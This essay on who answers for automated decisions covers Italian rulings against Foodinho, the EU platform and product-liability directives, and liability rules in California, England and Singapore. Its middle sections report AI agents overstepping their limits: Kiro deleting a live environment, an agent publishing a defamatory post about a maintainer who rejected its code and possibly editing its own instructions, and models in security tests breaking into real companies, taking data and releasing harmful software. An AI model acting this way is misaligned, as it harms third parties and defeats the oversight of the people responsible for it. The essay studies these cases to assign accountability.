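The Bologna court considered whether the rule was fair to riders as a group. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has examined whether a person could correct the result for a particular rider. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a company may sometimes fully automate important decisions about people, for example where a contract makes this necessary. But it must at least let them obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

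Foodinho, which runs Glovo's delivery business in Italy, used an "excellence score" to decide who could book shifts first and another system, Jarvis, to allocate orders. The Garante's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* reports that in June 2021 the authority found no suitable safeguards of this kind for either system, fined Foodinho €2.6 million and ordered it to introduce them. According to JD Supra, the authority also fined Deliveroo €2.5 million that year, partly because the company had not been open enough about the algorithms that assigned orders and booked shifts.

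The Garante began investigating Foodinho again after a rider died in a road accident during a delivery in Florence in October 2022. The company's system had sent the rider a message that the account was deactivated. Foodinho said that an employee had closed the account so that nobody else could use it, and that the message went out by mistake.

According to the resulting decision, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), the excellence score covered the rider's last 28 days on the platform, with recent days counting for more. In Florence, the number of orders delivered made up 45% of the score, customer ratings 33%, work at the busiest times 17%, and missed bookings 5%. Foodinho then rescaled the results across the whole city to run from 0 to 5. If the worst rider had 4 points and the best had 5, the worst got 0, and a rider with 4.5 got 2.5. A rider's score could therefore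 fall even if only other riders' work had changed.

Foodinho denied that these decisions were fully automated. It submitted an expert report that found 198 manual changes in seven days across Italy. More than 36,000 riders had made at least one delivery for the company that year. The Garante considered 198 far too few, and pointed out that these were changes to existing scores or to the number of places in a shift, so they did not show that anyone had decided what score a rider should get.

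Riders could complain about a customer's rating, but Foodinho didn't let them see which customer or order it came from, so they would have struggled to say what was wrong with it. Foodinho also gave no details of how it handled these complaints, and they concerned only one of the four parts of the score.

The company also said that a person checked each case before it permanently closed a rider's account. But its experts had selected the closures to study by searching for those linked to a staff member's email address, which would have missed any account that the system had closed by itself. In 2022 Foodinho closed 6,369 accounts and blocked accounts in another 53,861 cases. The Garante found that the blocks were automatic.

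The Garante counts human review only if the reviewer has the power and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data, so clicking "confirm" is not enough. It also cited a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that Article 22 can apply to an automated score if somebody else relies on it decisively. A company therefore can't avoid the rule simply by having an employee act on the score.

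Inspectors also found a second score, called "rating", that Foodinho had not known about. It belonged to a way of working that Glovo did not use in Italy, and the system had given every Italian rider the same value, 4.5. The score probably did riders little harm, but Foodinho could hardly have explained it without knowing it existed.

This time the fine was €5 million, and Enforcement Tracker again lists the missing safeguards among the breaches. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) adds that Foodinho had to prevent discriminatory uses of customer ratings. The 2021 order had demanded much the same, so the first fine evidently had not been enough to make Foodinho comply.

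### The Platform Work Directive

In 2024 the EU adopted the Platform Work Directive, which sets rules for companies that organise work through apps. Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that manage them, offer human review of significant decisions, and let workers contest decisions that affect their working conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Only a person may decide to suspend or fire a worker, and platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026).

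The rule on firing would not have helped much in Bologna, because riders with a low ranking weren't fired. They kept an active account but could be left with one hour of work a week. Riders could have demanded a human review if dropping from one group to another counts as a significant decision. The Garante's reasoning suggests that it should, since the Garante found that Foodinho's score significantly affected riders by controlling their access to shifts. Consultation might have been the most useful, because the unions could have asked, before any rider lost a place, what would happen to strikers.

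Only four of the 27 EU countries wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, cites the news site EUobserver for this count and says that about ten more had finished consultations or published plans. Unions warn that some countries intend to weaken their existing labour laws, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*.

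Riders in the other 23 countries still have rights under the GDPR, and regulators can impose much larger fines than Foodinho's. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to fire drivers.

### Reviewing a ranking that has already changed

Suppose a Deliveroo rider joins a strike one Friday and, as a result, cannot open the calendar until 5 p.m. on Monday. The rider complains, and the review takes two weeks, during which bookings open on two more Mondays. If the rider has worked every day since the strike, it may have dropped out of the 14-day record and the score may have recovered. A reviewer who looked only at the current ranking would find nothing wrong. At Foodinho, which opened bookings on Mondays and Thursdays, riders would have gone through four more booking rounds in those two weeks.

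The reviewer would need the ranking from that first Monday, including the other riders' scores, because each rider's group depended on them. A platform can make this available by saving the scores and the formula each time the calendar opens. The reviewer could then tell the rider how much the strike had lowered their score and whether the calendar would have opened for them at 3 p.m. without the strike. If the platform has not kept those records, the reviewer can only describe how the ranking usually works.

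Correcting the score is easy, since Deliveroo already had a program that did so after accidents. But the reviewer can't return the lost shifts, because other riders have worked them. The platform could pay the rider for the lost hours, although it would have to estimate how many the rider would have booked. If the 3 p.m. group has a fixed size, moving one rider into it also moves out another who may have done nothing wrong either.

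A reviewer with good records can therefore answer for a rider's place in the ranking on a particular Monday, even after the ranking has changed. But this will not help the next rider who strikes unless the reviewer can also change the rule. At Deliveroo, the reviewer would have needed the authority to add strikes to the list of excused absences.

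## Steps that AI agents chose for themselves, 2025 and 2026

A Deliveroo rider who lost work could at least ask about the rule that caused it, because the company had written one. An AI agent works out its steps while it runs, so it can do harm through a step that isn't in any written rule.

### From a goal to a cancelled backup

An agent combines a language model with a program that lets the model use tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a company's billing system. The program gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes out some reasoning and requests an action, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result before requesting the next one. This continues, without a person having to take part, until the model reports that it has finished or something stops it.

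If the office manager tells their agent to cut the software bill, it might list the firm's subscriptions, decide to look for unused ones, and cancel every service that no employee has opened for 90 days. That would include the backup service, which nobody opens until something has gone wrong. The cancellation is an emergent subtask, but it follows from a fairly sensible plan.

The manager approved the goal, connected the agent to the billing system and gave it permission to cancel subscriptions. All three approvals cover the backup service without naming it. Requiring the manager to confirm every action soon becomes unworkable. The AI developer Anthropic reports that in one security test in 2026, its model first came across a real company at its 1,816th action and went on to attack it. Someone confirming each action would already have approved 1,815 of them by then, and might well have approved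 the next one too.

The developer, like the manager, shapes what the agent does by setting limits and giving it standing instructions, as Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. Krook considers a user who gives an agent a lawful goal, which the agent then pursues by committing a crime. The agent can't have criminal intent, and neither the user nor the developer completely controls it, so Krook sees a responsibility gap. But complete control is a very high standard, as it was in Matthias's argument about lifts, and the manager did control whether the agent could cancel things without asking.

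### Kiro and the deleted environment

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing division, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. The Decoder attributes this account to people who spoke to the Financial Times.

Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the Financial Times report appeared in February 2026. The company blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service, which helps customers track their spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon had also told the newspaper that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved"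 (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*).

The two accounts largely agree about access. Hart (2026) explains in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* that Kiro normally needed two people to sign off on its changes. In this case it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected. Amazon did not say in its rebuttal whether Kiro had deleted anything.

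Broad permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon's explanation covers the error of granting those permissions and leaves out the error of deleting the environment. Amazon's comparison with other developer tools is also doubtful, because most tools delete a live system only when a person tells them to. The comparison with a manual action is better, but an engineer who had deleted the system by hand would have had to explain why they decided to do it.

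Amazon blamed a person rather than its AI agent, Kiro, though it named neither the engineer who used Kiro nor whoever had set the permissions. People usually worry about the opposite, that companies will blame their AI to escape responsibility, which some new laws forbid them to do in court. Blaming a person had a commercial advantage for Amazon, since it sells Kiro to other companies. It may also be partly right, because an engineer who runs an agent on a live system should first check what the agent can do there.

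Amazon's remedy fits both explanations, because it now requires a colleague to review access to live systems, which guards against mistakes by engineers and agents. When the Financial Times linked AI to later problems on Amazon's shopping site, Amazon replied in March 2026 that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that AI had not caused it. But this time the company added that its own systems had allowed a team's error "to have broader impact than it should have". That is a better description of the December incident too, because it puts some of the responsibility on whoever designed the controls.

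### An agent that wouldn't take no for an answer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the program faster. Shambaugh recognised the account as an AI agent and rejected the change, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

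Matplotlib's maintainers require a person to be involved in every contribution. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he had also set this task aside so that a beginner could learn from it. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, had researched him and published a piece of about 1,100 words, some of it untrue. He estimated that a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent.

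Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. In messages that Shambaugh published, the operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent's job was to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes. It also had to blog about its work so that the operator could read about it there instead of getting messages. When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its work, the operator usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me".

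The operator had approved the goal and the blog and allowed the agent to publish, but denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it only to "act more professional" and left it running.

The operator also shared the file that set out the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right, not to be unpleasant and not to reveal private information. Everything else was "fair game". The file contained no instruction to attack anyone. But the agent could edit the file itself, and the operator did not know when the line about not backing down was added. The agent may therefore have written some of its own instructions, whereas the manager in the shop at least knows which price limits they set.

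Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. His best evidence is the account's activity record, which he compiled with a reader's help. The account worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. That makes a person posing as an agent unlikely, but it doesn't rule out an instruction from the operator, who could have sent a message at any time. The operator also had good reason to play down their part, and nobody can check their story.

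Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people suppose whether the operator ordered the attack, because easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous either way. That is true of the danger, but the distinction matters for blame. An operator who ordered the attack acted maliciously, while one who told an agent to publish without asking, and then didn't read what it published, was careless. Either operator owes Shambaugh an explanation.

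The agent posted its own argument about who was responsible. It pointed out that a boss can retrain or dismiss an employee, and asked what an operator can do to an agent besides add a line to its instructions. The operator could have switched the agent off within minutes of seeing the post, which is more control than most bosses have over their staff.

But nobody could make the operator answer. They chose what to reveal, stayed anonymous and faced no formal consequences. Holding a model developer accountable instead would have been hard, because the operator had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

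Shambaugh compares this with what happened when the news site Ars Technica covered the story. One of its reporters used AI, which invented quotations from Shambaugh. The site admitted this within days, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. More than 1,300 comments followed from people who knew whom to complain to. Shambaugh wants rules that would make agents identifiable and traceable to their operators.

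### Security tests that reached real companies

Before AI developers release a model, they test how well it can break into computer systems. Some hire a company called Irregular to build these tests. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to find information hidden on another machine, by any method.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests that Irregular had built.

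Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet, and the instructions set no limits on where they could look. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and continued after recognising that it was real. It took user data and deleted records. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. A third model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

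Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. The model in that incident had tried to abandon the task eight times, but the test did not let it stop.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Irregular told NPR (2026) that the incident was the same kind as Anthropic's, but Meta would not give further details. Google has also confirmed that its models entered real companies' systems during tests, The Indian Express reported in September.

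### Developer, tester and open connection

At first, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to how the tests were set up. It described a "misunderstanding" with Irregular about internet access and said that neither company had known about the open connection. Either company could have checked it before the tests or watched the tests as they ran. Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This approach is useful for engineers because they can start work before the two companies agree on their shares of responsibility, but the words "as if" mean that it isn't quite an acceptance of responsibility.

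In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular said it had left internet access on unintentionally. It normally checked that its fictional companies didn't share a name with a real one, but had missed this match through "human oversight". According to Irregular, clients usually want results within 48 to 72 hours. The incidents happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Irregular also said that because the models are supposed to be attacking something, a monitor that looks for suspicious behaviour will find it everywhere.

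These difficulties are real, but they don't excuse the open connection, which someone could have found without reading any records of the models' work. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal standards for testing.

A misconfiguration can't explain all of that summer's incidents either. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) notes that OpenAI's agent got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

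In July, Anthropic said that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, and thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote in their reasoning. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it still attacked unless the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that its models had explained away inconvenient evidence and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

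Irregular, by contrast, said the incident involving the name showed nothing notable about any particular model, since most advanced models could have broken into such a poorly protected site. That may be right about ability, but models differ in how willing they are to do harm. In Anthropic's simulated version of the tests, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. The exact percentages probably don't apply to real systems, because the simulation was designed to tempt the models, and any model that concluded it was in a simulation was right.

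Anthropic also says that a decision people made long before the test probably contributed to the model's behaviour. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One had practised on tasks that were impossible to complete properly, where it could earn a reward only by giving up without cheating. Anthropic released the other version, which had not had this training, because employees found it much more usable. It now calls leaving out the training a mistake. To test the training's effect, it gave another version more of it. That version averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, while the released model averaged about 4.1.

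This is a better answer than "misconfiguration" because it identifies a choice and the reasons for it. People at Anthropic chose the less cautious model and can explain why, though none of them chose to attack a security company. They couldn't have foreseen the particular attack, but they could have foreseen that a model with less practice at giving up would be more likely to do something drastic when it got stuck.

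Anthropic has since asked its outside testers to commit to a list of precautions. They should:

- check before every test that the model can't reach the internet, unless the test requires it;
- make sure the task is possible, because agents that can't complete a task often look for another way;
- tell the model which systems are off limits, as an instruction and not just a description; and
- monitor each run as it happens and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

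Before July, each company could assume that the other was doing some of this. The list fills, at least on paper, what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would call a gap in active responsibility. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the incidents and interview its staff. METR can ask the questions that Bovens expects a forum to ask, but it can't impose a penalty.

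### Whom people blame

Companies may find it easier to spread the blame than they should, judging by experiments with nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026). In the first, 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to generate money. The AI did this by hacking into bank accounts, which the user had not suggested. Participants then rated the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on several questions.

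On average, participants rated the AI 80 and the user 42 for causing the losses, and 78 and 45 for blame. They also thought the AI was better able to foresee the result, by 68 to 38. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100, so a participant could blame both fully or neither at all.

Two more experiments varied who chose the goal and who chose the method, and swapped the roles of the person and the AI.

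| What happened | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person told the AI to hack bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The person asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told the person to hack bank accounts | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asked for money and the person chose to hack | 94 | 25 |

When either the user or the AI asked only for money and the other chose the crime, participants mostly blamed the one that chose the crime. But they gave a user who had only asked for money a blame rating of 50, compared with 25 for an AI that had done the same. They blamed the user about as much when the AI had chosen the goal itself. Perhaps people think that anyone who runs such a system should supervise it, whatever they asked it to do.

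The fourth experiment added the AI's developer, which had failed to run safety tests that could have revealed the problem. Participants thought the developer had contributed to the losses about as much as the AI had. Compared with people whose story left out the developer, they rated the AI about the same but held the user less responsible. The drop in the user's rating is surprising, because the new story also included the fact that the user had left the AI unsupervised, which ought to have made the user look worse.

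In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Participants gave the tool 79 for blame and the language model 70. They gave the user 28, down from 50 when the AI was described as a single system, although the user's actions were the same in both cases.

If people react to real incidents in the same way, a company has an incentive to describe its failures in as many parts as possible. "Our model used a tool in a contractor's test environment" may attract less blame than "we ran a test that attacked somebody", though both could accurately describe the same event.

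The experiments used one invented crime, and participants had nothing at stake. No version replaced the AI with a human assistant, so the experiments don't show whether people would have blamed the user more for an employee's crime than for a machine's. Participants also did not say who should explain the losses or repay them. An AI can't repay anyone, and if it can't deserve punishment either, high ratings like these are a sign of Danaher's retribution gap. The intuitions behind them may also matter in court because, as Carro and Lagnado note, judgments about legal causes often rest on common sense. A jury that shared these intuitions might treat a careless user leniently.

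### If a person had taken the same step

In all three incidents, a person could have done what the agent did, even if more slowly. The ownership test leaves a decision with the role that would have made it without the machine, so it is easier to apply here than to the shop's milk prices.

The test works best for the Kiro case. If an engineer had deleted the environment by hand, the team that ran the service would have answered to its managers, and Amazon to its customers. The same is true when the engineer uses an agent. The test doesn't determine how to divide the fault between the engineer who used Kiro and whoever set the permissions, but both presumably worked for Amazon, so Amazon can settle that internally. Customers can hold the company accountable without knowing the result.

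In the attack on Shambaugh, the agent's human predecessor is a volunteer programmer angry that a maintainer has refused their code. That programmer would be accountable for their own blog post and would risk their reputation among other programmers. But the agent's operator did not replace a volunteer and had no such reputation to protect. Applying the test literally would make the contributor accountable, and the only contributor was the agent.

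The agent's operator is like someone who hires an assistant, tells them to write a blog, and says not to ask before publishing. That employer would have to answer for what the assistant wrote about people the assistant met through work. This suggests that the operator is accountable, but it doesn't identify the operator. Anyone can find out who runs a bank's lending department, but Shambaugh still doesn't know who the agent's operator is, though he knew within days that it must have one.

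Two companies shared the work in the security tests. If Anthropic had sent an employee to take Irregular's test, Irregular would have been responsible for the open connection and the misleading name, and Anthropic for the employee's decision to continue after seeing signs that the target was real. Anthropic made a similar comparison in July, when it wrote that the effort Mythos 5 needed would probably have shown a human participant that this was no longer an exercise. On this view, Anthropic's September account is roughly right, and Meta's statement is incomplete because it mentioned only Irregular's misconfiguration.

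The comparison with people fails because of the number of tests. The three incidents that Anthropic first reported occurred in six of its 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. A company using people for such tests might have sent a few dozen, and probably none of them would have attacked a stranger by mistake. A company that runs over a hundred thousand tests should expect a few to go wrong in ways that nobody has imagined, and needs someone to watch for them. The ownership test can't identify who that should have been, because no one had that job when people took the tests.

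## Rules that name an answerable person in advance

Anthropic or its tester could have assigned someone, before the first run started, to watch those 141,006 test runs. Lawmakers and regulators can also decide who will answer for a machine before it causes harm. British regulators expect trading firms to name a senior manager responsible for their algorithms, and Champagne and Tonkens propose that a high-ranking person sign to accept responsibility for the machine.

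Four recent approaches to AI could apply to unowned decisions, because none depends on a person having made the same decision before. California has barred a defence, the European Union makes manufacturers pay even if they were not at fault, English lawyers expect judges to extend existing law, and Singapore asks organisations to tie each AI agent to somebody who authorises it.

### An excuse that California abolished

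In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to travel to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. In fact, he had to apply before the flight, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

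The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) analyses a bill to outlaw this kind of argument. It recounts the case but finds no example of a defendant winning with the argument, so the bill was a precaution. The bill became law as the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system and is sued over harm it allegedly caused may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

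Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about the AI. The version the committee analysed in June 2025 had no clause to prevent this. The final version expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the fault.

Suppose the office manager's firm keeps accounts for other businesses. Its agent cancels the backup service, a disk fails, and a client loses ten years of records. In a California court, the firm can no longer defend itself by saying that the agent acted alone. But it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the cancellation, or that the agent's developer was partly to blame. The client must still prove that the firm was careless. One of the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy,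 said that the bill would not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove.

The law therefore bars the crudest version of Matthias's argument, but a firm can still rely on his premises. The bar is still useful because it stops a firm from blaming its agent without explaining anything further. To claim that it could not have foreseen the cancellation, the firm has to say what it knew about the agent and how it tested it. The law does not say which of the people who developed, modified or used the system should answer, so the client has to choose among them.

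### European manufacturers pay without fault

The European Union's revised product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), go further. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, even if customers use it only through the cloud.

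The directive also lists who can be held liable. The first is the manufacturer, which includes a company that puts its own brand on somebody else's AI agent. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's official representative. If neither exists in the EU, the company that stores and ships the product is liable. A distributor can also become liable if it fails to name one of these companies within a month of being asked. Where several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them without first working out their shares.

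A business that builds software for its own use counts as a manufacturer, as does one that substantially modifies a product and then puts it into service. A business that only uses someone else's software is not on the list.

According to the directive's preamble, a company that builds a product capable of "unexpected behaviour" must still pay when that behaviour hurts someone. Matthias thought it unjust to hold a lift's maker responsible for behaviour it could not predict. Under the directive's reasoning, the maker is responsible because it chose to sell a lift that could behave unpredictably.

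The maker can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. If an AI agent does harm in a way no agent has before, the court will have to decide what the defect was. Perhaps nobody could have discovered that the agent would take that particular step, but if the defect is a tendency to do something drastic when stuck, developers have known about it for some time.

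Victims may find it hard to prove a defect in a neural network, so the directive gives them presumptions that the manufacturer can try to rebut. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. The preamble gives the example of a product that cannot keep legally required logs. A court must also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

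The main weakness of the directive, for unowned decisions, is the short list of losses it covers.

| What happens | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| A household robot injures a baby | Yes |
| A family's AI agent deletes its photographs | Yes, though there may be no loss to compensate if the family can restore them free of charge |
| An accounting firm's agent destroys a client's records | No, because the data is for professional use |
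| A shop's software charges someone 20 cents too much for milk | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| An advertising system steers Black students towards for-profit colleges | No, because discrimination alone does not count |

Most of the harm in the cases from Knight Capital to the AI agents falls outside the directive's list. Knight and the traders in *Quoine* lost money, Instacart's customers paid more for eggs, and Deliveroo's riders lost work. The security tests affected organisations, and only people can claim. Even the executive in Matthias's lift, who missed a meeting, would receive no compensation. The directive leaves other laws on such losses in place but does not add to them.

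*Agents IA* (2026), from the French site ActuIA, points out that companies selling agents under their own name will have to pay for injuries regardless of fault, but not for money the agent loses. It reports that JPMorgan leaves the losses from its AI agent with the customer, and the directive gives the bank no reason to change that.

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people who sue because somebody was at fault. It would have covered more than injuries and damaged property. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

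In October 2026, the European Parliament argued about reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the AI Act mainly sets duties for companies and fines for breaking them, so it does little for someone who wants compensation.

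Under the product directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. A developer whose unreleased model escapes from a test might use this defence. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants a new law that also covers testing and development. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have intensified the debate over harm done before a commercial launch. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

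### What English judges would do with existing law

England has no special law on liability for AI, and few cases have reached its courts. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement that tries to predict what judges will do. Courts may follow it but don't have to. The statement concerns harm that nobody caused deliberately. It leaves out several subjects, including data protection, public authorities' use of AI and contracts formed by AI, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, a member of the expert group that supported the work.

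The taskforce thinks contracts will usually determine who pays. When they don't, the main option is a negligence claim, in which the victim must show that someone owed them a duty of care, fell below the proper standard, and so caused foreseeable harm.

It rejects the idea that an organisation can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because an AI system is not a legal person and so can't commit a wrong. This is the opposite of functional equivalence. Under this view, a patient injured by a surgical robot could not claim from the hospital as they could if a surgeon had made the mistake.

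The patient might instead win by relying on a "non-delegable" duty, which remains with whoever owes it even if someone else does the work. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the final statement added an analysis of these duties. A hospital owes one to its patients, so if a faulty AI tool harms a patient, the hospital is likely to be liable even if it used the tool carefully. It can then seek a contribution from the developer.

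A non-delegable duty comes from the relationship between two parties, so it applies whether or not anyone used to make the decision. Suppose a warehouse program resets every worker's pace each minute, which no supervisor ever did, and a worker injures their back trying to keep up. The employer owes its employees a safe system of work and can't escape that duty by blaming the program. The milk shopper has no comparable protection, because a shop owes its customers no general duty to charge them all the same, and English negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses.

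The taskforce also distinguishes between developers. Someone who builds a narrow application, such as a tool for reading medical scans, may owe patients a duty of care if they should have known that it made errors a radiologist would miss. The developer of the general-purpose model it runs on is unlikely to be liable for uses that developer could not foresee. British product liability law will rarely help claimants, because it generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. If an AI agent deletes their photographs, a family in Paris may be able to rely on the new directive, but a family in London would have to claim under its contract or prove carelessness.

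Lawyers have interpreted what the statement says about highly autonomous systems differently. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the more an AI system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce accepts that courts may struggle to hold providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless the law develops. These views can both be true, because when an agent chooses its own steps, its user is less responsible and the developer becomes the more obvious person to hold liable, but the developer may not have foreseen those steps either.

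### Showing what caused the harm

To win damages in England, a victim must normally show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's breach of duty. In the backup case, the court would compare what happened with what would have happened if the firm had taken proper care, so it wouldn't need to imagine a clerk doing the agent's job. If the firm should have required the agent to ask before cancelling anything, an expert could rerun the agent a hundred times with that setting. If the backup survived in 80 of those runs, the firm's carelessness probably caused the loss.

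The experiment is possible only if the firm kept the agent's instructions and settings and knows which model it used. If a defendant failed to keep records, the taskforce thinks a court could draw inferences against that defendant or treat the victim's evidence more generously.

Suppose an office, a software vendor and a model developer each make a careless error, and any two of these errors would have been enough to destroy the data. Each company can truthfully say that the data would have been lost even without its own error. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why a court could not hold a company liable for materially contributing to the damage. This would help where agents or linked computers interact and each company blames another.

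*Fairchild*, a 2002 case about workers whose employers had exposed them to asbestos, took a still more generous approach. Scientists could not tell which exposure had caused a worker's cancer, so the judges accepted a material increase in risk as enough to hold each employer liable. This resembles Himmelreich's view that a commander answers for imposing a risk even without controlling the result. English courts have not applied the *Fairchild* approach outside personal injury, so victims who lost only data or money cannot rely on it.

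### A name for every agent

The three approaches so far mostly hold a company accountable. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's media and communications regulator, IMDA, also covers accountability within the company. Singapore launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026 and has since updated it. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that the framework is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents whether or not they follow it.

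Under the heading "Make humans meaningfully accountable", Singapore's framework for agentic AI recommends that organisations allocate responsibilities among their staff and with outside companies, such as the model's developer. Each agent should have a unique identity, which the organisation ties to the agent's supervisor. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes this supervisor as a human user or department that authorises the agent's actions.

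In practice, an organisation can keep a register with an owner for every agent. The entry for the office manager's agent might read:

- **Owner:** the office manager.
- **Goal:** reduce spending on software.
- **May do alone:** read invoices and cancel services that cost under $50 a month.
- **Must ask first:** cancel anything that stores the firm's data.
- **Who can switch it off:** the owner or the IT desk, at any hour.

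The manager is then the decision owner for whatever the agent does, including subtasks that come up along the way and that the entry doesn't mention. Writing the entry can also prevent harm, because somebody who has to list what the agent may do alone will probably think of the backup service, or at least of data in general.

The framework's wording leaves some gaps. A department can't be questioned in the way a person can, and its head may have changed since somebody switched the agent on. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes the supervisor as an agent or a user. If one AI agent can supervise another, the register has to list each supervisor in the chain until it reaches a person.

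Naming an owner for each agent also doesn't cover what several agents do together. If both sellers of the $23.7 million fly book had named an owner for their pricing program, neither owner would have been in charge of the price the two programs produced together. Someone would need authority over the interaction, which is hard to arrange between companies that don't know their programs are reacting to each other.

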